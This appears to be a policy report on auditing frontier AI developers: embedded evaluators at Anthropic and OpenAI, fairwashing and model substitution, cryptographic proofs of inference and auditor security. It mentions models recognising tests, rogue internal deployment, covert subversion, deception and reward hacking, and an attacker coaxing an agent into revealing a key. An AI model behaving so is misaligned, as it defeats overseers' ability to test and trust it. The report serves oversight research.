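Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) uses the incident to argue that testing the final version comes too late. A model can do serious harm inside the company long before release, for example by starting a rogue deployment or corrupting the training of its successor. Many risks also depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model, as with Anthropic's failure to filter its contractors' conversations. Apollo also cites evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested.

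An embedded evaluator is meant to address these problems by working inside the company while it trains and uses its models. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper from the AI governance research centre GovAI, argues that this allows deeper and more flexible assessments. Embedding can also be more secure than remote access, presumably because sensitive files can stay on the developer's machines.

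The OpenAI visits show why access requests should be flexible. METR's team partly escaped the catch-22 that Cen and colleagues described, because they learned what a complete set of transcripts would look like by working with an incomplete one. An auditor who had to specify every document in advance would probably have asked for the wrong ones.

GovAI recommends that developers start with three areas: how they monitor AI agents used internally, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the models are aligned. It wants the assessments to be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear route for raising serious concerns. The Hugging Face investigation, by contrast, started after the damage and ended with the report.

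### The September pledges

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators permanent access to the company (Nolan, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, 2026). He called on every leading developer to give an embedded team "ongoing, employee-like access", in a passage quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026). The team would check whether the developer kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the models and how they were trained. Amodei said Anthropic would grant this access whether or not other developers did.

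*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Sam Altman made the same promise for OpenAI that day. The Hugging Face incident had recently drawn public attention to the risk of losing control of AI.

Neither promise settled what "employee-like" meant. Within a week more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations had signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, backed it, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026). The signatories wanted all leading developers to embed evaluators, and they attached conditions:

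- The developer should not own or govern the evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make any payment depend on what it finds. The evaluator should keep full editorial control.
- Each developer should embed several organisations with different expertise, and encourage them to say where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff.
- Evaluators should disclose their methods, their findings, the access they had and the terms they worked under.

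On 22 September OpenAI published its own list of four areas for outside assessors to test and seven principles for the work. One principle was that the company should have time to fix problems before assessors disclose them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). This is common for security flaws, where early disclosure can help attackers. It is harder to justify for a finding that a company broke its own safety policy, because customers and regulators might need to know before the company has fixed the problem.

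Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published eight days later, warned that embedding "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on decisions. Apollo proposed that evaluators build each assessment around a specific safety claim by the developer and try to verify or refute it.

### Who can see what

Anthropic moved first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, that a METR team had started work with employee-like access. The team has six members, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A Ukrainian news report, Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), gives more of the terms. METR's staff have company laptops, office space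 and internal tools roughly equivalent to those of Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require some redactions.

Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and has held early talks with others, including Hugging Face. One reason the company gives for using evaluators is that it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. An evaluator can see this material and tell the public what it implies.

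OpenAI announced four agreements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe the terms of two of them. Transluce is a nonprofit laboratory that studies how AI models behave. The other two assessors are Goodfire, a company that specialises in interpretability (the study of a model's inner workings), and METR.

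| Team | Question | What the team can see | People and timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | How risky are Anthropic's models and practices, and what do its incidents reveal? | Internal tools roughly on a par with those of Anthropic's own risk teams, and staff whom Anthropic encourages to talk | Six people, with a pledge of ongoing access |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Could models covertly work against their developer, and would OpenAI's safeguards detect it? | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, test results, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour, and some researchers | Six people for four months |
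| Goodfire at OpenAI | What do a model's internals reveal about problems during training? | Model internals, analysed with Goodfire's own software | Interpretability researchers, who will publish findings as they go |
| METR at OpenAI | What misbehaviour did OpenAI's tests and monitors miss in one very large training run? | Samples of checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | A first phase limited to the one run |
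| Transluce at OpenAI | How well do OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking? | A handful of models with raw chain of thought, selected internal tests, many transcripts and safety documents | Six weeks from early December |

Apollo's assignment follows the claim-based design it had proposed. Its team will test four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it if they did.

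METR's first phase covers OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments within that run. OpenAI has also provisionally agreed to let METR test its monitoring software again. In an earlier test, which METR reported in October, two researchers with three weeks of deep access found that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when they began, which no test of a released chatbot could have revealed.

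Transluce can ask for more access as its work proceeds, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI also had to approve each member of the embedded team, and could screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. If the two sides disagree, Transluce can take the matter to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

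### The dispute over "employee-like" access

Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) say the same about the whole programme. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that the assignments were very narrow and that only two of the four teams seemed able to talk to employees. None of the teams could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work.

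OpenAI approves a list of employees whom Apollo's assessors may speak to. If anyone else approaches an assessor, the assessor must tell OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, so an engineer who wanted to warn Apollo about a problem would have to accept that OpenAI would find out. In 2025, by contrast, METR could contact Anthropic employees privately.

Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for the outside researchers in the Hugging Face investigation until the company fired him and two other safety employees in October. He argued that embedded auditing works only if auditors get employee-level access "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job", and called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise". Korbak is in dispute with OpenAI, but the published terms support his description of the access.

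OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and can request an official statement about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the teams were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models OpenAI's researchers use. OpenAI also said, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, that it sets access according to what each evaluation needs.

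A narrow question is easier to audit, as Raji and colleagues advised, and an assessor with a precise claim to test can tell whether the records are sufficient. But an embedded evaluator is also supposed to find problems that nobody thought to ask about. All four OpenAI assignments concern models during training and internal use, so none of the teams would be looking for a gap in OpenAI's biological weapons filters for customers.

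Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot as valuable, voluntary work with credible partners, but considers it a retreat from Altman's September pledge. OpenAI says the programme meets its commitments under a separate industry agreement, the White House Accord, and he finds that plausible. On the evidence so far, Anthropic's arrangement is much closer to what both chief executives promised. OpenAI has admitted more organisations than Anthropic, but each has access to a smaller part of the company. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled its terms.

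### Dependence on the host

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside large banks. Gyges rejects the comparison because a bank cannot remove its supervisors, while Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. He also considers METR too small for the job and too close to the company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to step aside.

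METR's own account of the OpenAI investigation lends some support to his argument. METR wrote that its team knew its work might discourage companies from inviting investigators after future incidents. This concern affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. METR stands by its conclusions and deserves credit for its candour, but an auditor with a legal right of entry would not have had to consider whether companies would invite investigators again.

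Declining payment makes an embedded team less dependent on the developer, but the team still needs the developer's laptops, computing power and goodwill. It also relies on the developer's word for facts it cannot check, as METR did when OpenAI said the transcripts it supplied were unredacted.

Gyges shows that METR cannot make Anthropic do anything, but METR's work can still be useful because it can inform people who do have power. Three weeks after Anthropic announced the arrangement, METR published its assessment of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. NPR reported that the assessment had raised concern about AI systems that build their successors and had prompted calls for new regulation. An embedded evaluator without authority needs some freedom to publish and someone outside the company willing to act on its findings.

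### A small field of evaluators

METR led the Hugging Face investigation and now has teams or agreements at both Anthropic and OpenAI. It announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so people who can judge a training run are probably harder for it to find than money. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said of the Anthropic arrangement that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

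Apollo Research's *All Science Papers*, a page of research summaries, argues for concentrating the work in a few specialist bodies. Developers know their own training runs better than any outsider could, but detecting a model that secretly pursues its own goals takes different skills, which a specialist can develop once and use at several companies. Apollo adds that this works only if outside assessment becomes the norm. If only one developer cooperates, the specialist has little to compare and a reason to please its only client.

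Concentrating this work in a few evaluators has drawbacks too. If METR's methods miss a type of fault, that fault could go unnoticed at two rival companies. A small field also makes the choice of evaluator more contentious, because the developer can favour a group it already knows and critics can suggest few alternatives.

Goodfire is the most doubtful choice among OpenAI's four. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to improve their models, and Mowshowitz says this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's work may well help OpenAI build safer models, but by the distinctions Raji and colleagues use, it resembles paid help with a company's own product more than external oversight. The open letter's signatories wanted evaluators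 to have no other significant business with the company they assess.

### A few insiders or many outsiders

A developer could use the same effort to give six people deep access or hundreds of researchers limited access. Several teams with limited access can together be more likely to find a fault than one team with deep access. Suppose an embedded team has a 70 per cent chance of finding a fault, and three outside teams with less access each have a 50 per cent chance. If the outside teams work independently, the chance that all three miss the fault is 0.5³, or 12.5 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for the embedded team.

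The calculation fails when the fault appears only in records that outsiders cannot open, because then no number of outside teams can find it. It also fails when the outside teams all run the same popular tests, because they will tend to miss the same things.

Many outsiders are therefore well placed to investigate the lender's fairness gap, since they can each submit applications that resemble those of different communities. They can also find a chatbot's failures in less common languages, which six people in one office are unlikely to notice. Checking a claim about how a developer trained its chatbot, or how it watches the agents it uses internally, requires someone inside the company. Transluce says that embedded assessments cannot replace other kinds of public scrutiny, and plans to continue its own public research while its staff work at OpenAI.

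## Checking that the system shown is the system in use

Nothing in a chatbot's reply identifies the model that wrote it, so an auditor with an account on a developer's server has to trust the developer about which model is answering. METR similarly had to take OpenAI's word that its transcripts were unredacted.

A developer could give the auditor a better model than its customers get. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists shortcuts that would save a provider money. The provider could use an older or smaller model, round the weights to fewer digits (quantization), drop the early part of a long conversation, cut the reasoning short, or reuse a stored answer to a similar question. A developer could also recognise the auditor's account and treat it differently, choose which records to hand over, or change the system during the study.

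These problems can arise without any intent to deceive the auditor. A company may send some customers to a cheaper model only because its servers are busy. OpenAI's first search for transcripts in the Hugging Face investigation missed most of the relevant activity.

### Fairwashing

Fairwashing means manipulating an audit so that an unfair system looks fair. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) describes an arms race between companies that fake compliance and auditors who try to detect it. Some techniques designed to make models fairer can also help a company fake an audit result.

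*Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) proves that in one common situation the auditor can't win. Suppose a platform provides the only interface the auditor can use, and knows both the auditor's queries Q and the fairness score μ that the auditor will calculate from the answers. The law requires a score of at least τ. The platform can then follow a simple rule:

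- if μ(real model, Q) ≥ τ, return the real model's answers;
- otherwise, return answers from a substitute model whose score is at least τ.

An honest platform and a cheating one both give the auditor compliant answers, so no analysis of those answers can tell them apart. Asking the same question twice doesn't help, because the platform can keep its false answers consistent.

The lender can cheat by changing only a few answers. Suppose its auditor sends 400 real past applications from each group, and the model approves 280 from one group (70 per cent) and 248 from the other (62 per cent). If the permitted gap is 5 points, the lender only has to turn 12 of the second group's rejections into approvals, or 1.5 per cent of the 800 answers.

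The proof no longer applies if the auditor has a second source. By asking applicants, for example, the auditor might learn what the lender really decided on 100 of those 800 applications, chosen at random. The chance that at least one decision contradicts the interface would then be about 80 per cent. ProPublica's COMPAS scores were also safer because they came from Broward County's records of actual use, not from an interface built for auditors. Access to a model's internals can help too, as Goyal and colleagues found with swapped answers.

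A lender can also mislead an auditor with genuine records. It could hand over 500 files from each group, chosen so that 350 in each are approvals, and the auditor would find no gap in approval rates. To prevent this, the auditor should draw the sample from a full list of applications and check the list against an independent count.

### The Facebook election studies

A dispute over research on Facebook shows how a change to the system can complicate even a carefully planned study. In August 2020, Facebook (now Meta) announced that 17 outside academics would work with its researchers to study how Facebook and Instagram affected people during the US election (Facebook, 2020). The company would not pay the academics. Both sides would register their hypotheses before the studies began, and the company could remove confidential or personal information from papers but not block them. According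 to UT Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*, Meta could reject a study design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons.

*Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* (Hendrix, 2023) includes an interview with Michael Wagner, a journalism professor who observed the project for more than 500 hours. He said the academics could check code and watch Meta's researchers run analyses on a shared screen, but did not get raw data on individual users. Outsiders usually get such data by becoming temporary employees, which these academics had refused to do to stay independent.

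Former Meta employees told Wagner that the company's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything. One team asked for data on who follows whom, and Meta refused. After *Science* accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher said the team could have used network data after all. Wagner could not tell whether this was evasion or a misunderstanding. He judged the studies rigorous and trustworthy, but called the arrangement "independence by permission".

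In one of the studies, published in *Science* in 2023, Andrew Guess and colleagues gave a random group of Facebook users a feed with the newest posts first, while a control group kept the usual algorithmic feed. The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020. The share of untrustworthy content was 40.9 per cent lower in the algorithmic feed.

But the feed during those months included 63 emergency "break-glass" changes that Meta had introduced around the election. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that the study did not report them. Meta designed the changes to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible. Using a separate dataset from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that the share of news views in the algorithmic feed that went to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24 per cent after election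 day.

For every 100 units of untrustworthy content in the chronological feed, the algorithmic feed had 59.1. If the emergency changes had reduced that figure by 24 per cent throughout the experiment, the ordinary algorithm would have shown 59.1 / 0.76, or about 78 units. That is 22 per cent less than the chronological feed, rather than 41 per cent less. This estimate is rough, and the true correction is probably smaller, because the drop began on 3 November, well into the experiment. The two teams also defined untrustworthy content differently.

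Jackson (2024), in *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures*, reports that the researchers stand by their process and results. They had acknowledged in the paper that a different ranking system might have given different results. Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*, a repost of a Wall Street Journal story, reports that Meta said it had been transparent with the researchers about its actions during the study, and that an editor at *Science* said no correction was warranted.

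Outsiders still can't settle the question, because Meta has not published the full list of changes. Jackson helped write a leaked congressional memo that describes 12 of the 63 changes. One made posts less visible if they contained keywords associated with claims of voter fraud. Meta switched it off on 30 November, more than three weeks before the experiment ended, and restored it after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January. The control group's feed therefore changed more than once during the experiment.

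Nobody has shown that Meta made the changes to influence the research, and the election gave it an obvious reason to make them. But registering hypotheses in advance stopped only the researchers from changing their plans. Bagchi and colleagues note that platforms don't register changes to their algorithms, so a company that knew it was being studied could temporarily improve its feed. *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), a commentary from the University of Technology Sydney, makes the same objection to the control group in a newer study.

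### Comparing the audited and public versions

The easiest check is to send the same questions to the auditor's version and the public version. The auditor reaches the public version through accounts the developer can't link to the auditor. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so even identical models will give different replies. The auditor therefore has to compare rates, such as how often each version refuses, rather than individual replies.

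Suppose the auditor's version refuses 14 per cent of 1,000 borderline questions and the public version refuses 10 per cent. The margin of error on the difference is about 2.8 points, so the 4-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The cause could still be innocent, such as a different system prompt, so the auditor needs to know the settings of both versions.

Occasional substitution is much harder to detect. If the public service sends only a fraction q of requests to the other model, the difference shrinks to q × 4 points. At q = 5 per cent, the difference is 0.2 points, and the auditor needs 1/q², or 400, times as many questions to detect it, which is 400,000 to each version. Song says that none of the listed shortcuts is detectable from the text alone when a provider uses it rarely.

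An auditor who has the weights, the full prompt and the random seed that determined the choice of words can run better tests. They can rerun the model and compare the new output, or fingerprints of the activations, with the original. Song notes that customers of a closed model never have all three. An embedded evaluator might have them if the developer let the evaluator rerun a sample of customers' requests on the developer's machines.

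### Committing to a model

A cryptographic commitment lets a developer fix its model in advance without revealing it. One standard way to make one is a Merkle tree:

1. The developer collects everything that determines the answers, including the weights, the number format, the system prompt and the rule for choosing words, and splits it into blocks.
2. It adds a secret random number to each block and runs the result through a hash function, which turns any data into a short code. Changing one weight changes the code completely, and nobody knows a practical way to find two blocks with the same code.
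3. It hashes the codes in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one code is left.
4. It publishes this last code, called the root, before the auditor chooses any questions.
5. If the auditor later asks about a block, the developer reveals the block, its secret number and the neighbouring codes on the way up to the root. The auditor recalculates the root and compares it with the published one. For a million blocks, this takes only 20 neighbouring codes.

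After step 4, any change the developer makes to the model will show up when someone checks the altered block. With a public series of dated commitments, readers of Guess and colleagues' paper could also have seen when Facebook's ranking system changed, though not what the changes did.

But the developer could commit to one model and answer customers with another, so the auditor also needs evidence that connects individual answers to the published root.

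### Spot checks

An auditor doesn't need to verify every answer. If a fraction q of the answers comes from another model, and the auditor verifies n answers chosen at random, then

chance of catching at least one swap = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If a developer uses a different model for 5 per cent of answers and the auditor verifies 60, the chance of catching at least one swapped answer is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95 per cent. If only 1 per cent are swapped, the auditor needs to verify 299 answers for the same confidence. The developer must not know in advance which answers the auditor will pick. The sample also has to come from real use, because a developer that swaps models only for questions in Swahili could pass any number of checks in English.

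The same idea works within a single answer. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the provider records the steps of the model's calculation in a Merkle tree, then reveals randomly chosen parts so a checker can test whether each revealed step follows from the one before. In tests on an image classifier and a 7-billion-parameter language model, this cut the time needed to produce a proof from minutes to milliseconds.

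Checks of this kind can miss small amounts of cheating. At the default settings of Song's system, which also samples parts of the calculation, a provider could skip just under half of the work on every answer and still pass. Song defends this because realistic shortcuts, such as using a cheaper model, spoil nearly the whole calculation. Lowering the tolerance from 50 to 10 per cent raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and the resources needed for each proof by a factor of 6.6.

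### Zero-knowledge proofs

Revealing parts of a calculation can expose the weights or a customer's data. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) defines it as a way for one party to prove a statement to another without revealing anything else. Here, the developer proves that it knows weights that match the published commitment and produce a given answer to a given question.

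These systems typically turn the calculation into equations between polynomials. Two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points, so one wrong step changes the polynomial almost everywhere. A checker who compares the polynomials at one random point will therefore almost certainly notice the error, while an ordinary spot check could easily miss one wrong step among a million. If d is a million and the point is chosen from 10²⁰ possible numbers, the chance of missing the error is at most one in 10¹⁴.

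Developers of such systems often had paying customers in mind. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues) and *NANOZK* (Wang, 2026) both warn that a provider could save money by secretly using a smaller or cheaper model. These proofs could also serve an auditor. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) showed how to use them as evidence that a model with fixed, private weights reached a stated accuracy or fairness score.

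This could stop the lender from passing an audit with a substitute model. The lender would commit to its scoring model, the auditor would choose the applications, and every answer would come with a proof that the committed model produced it. Real applicants would need proofs against the same commitment. Otherwise the lender could commit to the fair model for the audit and keep using the unfair one.

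### FlashProve and the cost of proof

Proofs for large language models were too slow to be practical until recently. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype that its researchers built with colleagues at the universities EPFL and MIT and the company StarkWare. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion parameters, of which about 17 billion are active for each token. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives these figures for one Nvidia H100 chip:

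| Step | Cost |
|---|---|
| Commit to the weights | About 39 minutes, once for roughly 16 million requests |
| Download the commitment | 6.5 MB |
| Produce proofs | About 110 tokens a second |
| Store or send one proof | 18.78 MB for a request of 1,024 tokens |
| Check one proof | About 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 on one |
| Extra computing, compared with running the model normally | About 72 times per chip, or 94 at the heaviest load tested |

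Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, reports that FlashProve needs about nine seconds to prove that a model produced 1,000 tokens of output, while one earlier system needed 14.3 hours for the same model.

At these speeds, proving 60 answers of 1,024 tokens would take one chip a little over nine minutes. The auditor would download about 1.1 GB and spend 17 minutes checking the proofs. Proving every answer would multiply a developer's computing bill by more than 70, but proving one in a thousand would add only 7 to 9 per cent.

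The obstacle to such sampling is that the proof may not match the model as the developer runs it. Chips normally do a model's arithmetic with rounded decimal numbers, while Song says that FlashProve and similar systems prove a version that uses whole numbers. In long texts, the two versions can produce different words. When two words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference in rounding can change which one the model picks, and then everything after it, so an honest developer might be unable to prove an answer its model really gave.

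*Sable* (2026) describes a system that avoids the mismatch by specifying every step of the served calculation exactly, including the rule for picking words. A proof for one sequence of 4,096 tokens is 134.8 MiB, and checking it takes 19 seconds on one processor core. *Sable* also notes that FlashProve was tested on a third party's compressed release of Llama 4 Maverick, with weights stored in 4 bits. Song's system leaves the normal arithmetic alone and accepts small rounding differences. It is at an earlier stage, and a proof for a model with just 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds of GPU time.

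An auditor also has to trust the checking software. Anthropic's team wrote one checker in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, and a faster one in C++. The two agreed on every test proof. But Pogorelec reports that the team does not promise that its paper, Lean protocol and running code all describe the same system, so someone still has to compare them by hand.

Secure chips that certify which program they are running offer another route, though the auditor then has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

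### What a proof leaves out

A proof that an answer came from the committed model doesn't cover the rest of the product. For example, the first version of Song's system excludes separate classifiers, although a developer could commit to those individually. A proof covering only the model would have been valid for all the contractor conversations that Anthropic failed to filter. It also wouldn't reveal that a model had behaved better because it recognised a test, since the weights would be the same whether or not it was being tested.

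## Security: what can leak and how access is protected

Thieves have a reason to target an auditor who can rerun customers' requests on the original weights. Anyone who copied the weights could run the model without paying to train it, and could train it to stop refusing dangerous requests. The weights can be stolen even if the auditor is honest, because a thief can use the auditor's password.

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) sorts the security risks of third-party access into seven categories: theft of the model, reconstruction of its abilities, tampering, bypassed safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen credentials, and access that continues after the audit. RUSI, a British defence think tank, published the paper with Google's support after consulting 39 experts. The paper argues that because these risks remain poorly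 mapped, developers restrict access and evaluators go without information they need.

### What each kind of access exposes

| Access | What could leak | How it could happen |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Some of the model's abilities, and text it memorised in training | A rival trains a cheaper model on the replies, or a user gets the model to repeat training text |
| Output probabilities | The model's size and parts of its design | Someone analyses the probabilities for thousands of prompts |
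| Raw chain of thought | The model's way of reasoning | A rival collects it in bulk and trains on it |
| Version without safeguards | Dangerous help, for example with a cyberattack | A tester misuses the model, or a thief uses the tester's login |
| Fine-tuning and access to filters | Ways around the safeguards | An attacker learns which methods work and reuses them |
| Copy of the weights | The whole model | A thief copies the file and runs it anywhere |
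| Training data, code and records | Training methods and users' personal data | Someone copies the files or remembers what they say |
| Staff and offices | Training methods, release dates and security arrangements | An auditor repeats a remark to a competitor |

Even ordinary customers can extract information from a model by training another model on its replies, which is known as distillation. OpenAI's *Security* news page lists a September 2026 post about disrupting a coordinated distillation campaign. A developer therefore can't remove the risk by turning auditors away, and should ask how much an auditor's access would add to the risk it already accepts from customers.

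Output probabilities add a little. To choose the next token, a model multiplies its last layer's d activations, h, by a table of weights, W, with one row for each possible token:

scores = W × h

Suppose the model has 100,000 possible tokens and d is 8,000. Every list of 100,000 scores is then a mixture of the same 8,000 columns of W. An auditor who collects 10,000 full lists will find that about 8,000 of them can be combined to produce the rest, which reveals d. Charnock and colleagues cite this kind of analysis as a way for evaluators to uncover a model's architecture. The developer can make the analysis harder by returning only a few probabilities per question. This is enough for a multiple-choice test, where the auditor needs only the probabilities of the answer letters.

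How well a developer can contain a secret depends partly on its length. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) distinguishes "diffuse" secrets, such as training data, which are valuable only in bulk, from "concentrated" ones, such as a training method that someone could explain in a few sentences. Limiting outgoing data protects bulk secrets well. If a model's weights fill a terabyte and the auditor's machine can send out only one gigabyte a day, copying them would take 1,000 days. The same limit would not stop a two-sentence description of a training method from leaking, and the auditor could memorize it anyway.

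### METR's two incidents

Auditors also hold secrets, and hackers have tried to find them. METR (2026) described two security incidents from that spring. METR sorts its data into four categories and uses information barriers to keep most of its own staff from accessing the last two.

| Category | Data | Keys that give access to models |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Published | Results and transcripts already online | None |
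| 2. Generic model access | Unpublished results and outputs from public models | Keys to public models |
| 3. Sensitive model access | Outputs from private models, or outputs that include hidden chain of thought | Keys to private models, hidden chain of thought or models without their usual safeguards |
| 4. Highly sensitive information | Architectures, training processes, release dates and internal incidents | None listed |

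In March 2026 a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. The researcher meant to protect the server with a Google login, but the AI-written application on it had a flaw that silently turned the login off. The server was open to the internet for several days, and an attacker found it. The attacker asked one of the agents for its key to a developer's models, installed a way to get back in, and used credits worth about $600,000 over three weeks.

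METR was slow to notice partly because its own tests use huge numbers of tokens and often produce strange errors. METR also had no bill to check, because the developer had provided the credits for free, and no way to cap spending on the key. The damage could have been worse, but the researcher had no access to category 3 or 4 material, so the stolen key worked only on public models.

In early May someone warned METR that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and perhaps to reach the most advanced models. The hackers used AI agents to look for weaknesses and tried to trick staff into giving up their logins. Around the same time, METR accidentally exposed a database query tool through its public transcript viewer, and a bug in the tool gave access to unpublished results. The database should have contained only category 2 data, but METR had put some category 3 outputs in it by mistake.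 METR took the tool down during the attack and restored it a few days later without noticing the bug. An independent security researcher then found and reported the bug, and METR paid a reward.

METR believes nobody took sensitive data in either incident. The hackers had probed the query tool in passing, but METR found no sign that they discovered the bug. To take data, they would also have had to find and download the right transcripts without triggering an error message. This argument is plausible but not proof. It is also METR's judgement of its own security, although METR investigated with an outside security firm, Calif.

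METR has since moved its public applications to a separate system so that a mistake in one can't expose internal data. It hired a security lead, added spending alerts where it could, and made its keys expire sooner. Researchers now need a security review before they put an application online, and METR has tightened its rules on storing its keys and data on personal machines.

### Code names, company laptops and reading rooms

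The simplest protection is to limit how many people know a secret. When a developer gives METR an unreleased model, METR assigns it an animal code name, such as "playful-panda", and staff use that name even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is. Only researchers working on that evaluation can generate or read the model's replies. New staff practise answering awkward questions in mock conversations.

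METR's guidance also covers less obvious leaks. A meeting title might appear on the screen outside a conference room, or an employee might bet on a public forecasting site using inside knowledge. Even saying that METR does not have a certain model can help a listener work out which one it does have.

These rules and the controls on METR's computers were already in place in February 2026, but they could not protect a key that a researcher copied to a personal server a month later. A developer can reduce this kind of risk by supplying the auditor's computer, as Anthropic does for METR's embedded team. It can also give the auditor an account that expires automatically, limit access to the files the work requires, and record which files the auditor reads.

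For the most sensitive documents, Charnock and colleagues suggest reading rooms on the developer's premises, with escorts and background checks, as in other industries. Auditors could still remember what they read there, such as a training method. This matters more when the same evaluator works for competing developers, as METR does for Anthropic and OpenAI, because its staff might unintentionally pass on what they have learned. The usual protection is a nondisclosure agreement, which can deter leaks but can't make leaked information secret again.

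All these measures take the developer's staff time. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to coordinate each evaluation and using standard terms, so the two sides don't have to negotiate every rule from the beginning.

### Running the auditor's tests on the developer's machines

An auditor can work with a model's internals without receiving the weights. The developer keeps the model on its own servers and publishes a list of permitted operations, such as reading one layer's activations or fine-tuning on a set of examples. The auditor sends prompts and code, and the server runs them and returns only the results.

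Suppose an auditor wants to run a lie detector on 1,000 replies, using 8,000 activations from each. Exporting the activations would send out eight million numbers. If the server runs the detector instead, it sends back only 1,000 scores. The auditor can still test the claim, and a thief who intercepted the scores would learn very little about the model.

Apollo Research proposes similar arrangements for studying a training run. The evaluator could send the developer a fixed set of tests to run on checkpoints, or instructions for an AI system that grades the training data. For example, the system could score how strongly each sample suggests that the model was gaming its training, and the developer could return only the top-scoring samples. Apollo suggests starting with an old training run, or with the data used between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave very differently.

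Apollo admits that evaluators would almost certainly need some raw data to improve their grading instructions. The developer also has to run an outsider's code inside its own systems, although Apollo thinks AI agents could first check it for hidden dangers.

A bigger weakness is that the developer can see the auditor's tests. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) criticises many proposals for secure audits, including two that use zero-knowledge proofs, because they protect only the developer's secrets. If the test questions reach the developer, they could end up in the next model's training data, even by accident, which would inflate that model's score. Some questions are also dangerous to share, such as a government's questions about biological weapons.

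### How a secure enclave works

A secure enclave protects both sides' secrets. It is a sealed environment on a computer, and even the computer's owner can't read what is inside. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how a developer and an auditor can use one:

1. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip and publishes certificates that let anyone check the chip's signature.
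2. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything in the enclave's memory.
3. The chip computes a hash of the software in the enclave and signs the result. The developer and the auditor each check that it matches the software they agreed on.
4. The developer sends in the weights and the auditor sends in the questions, both over encrypted connections.
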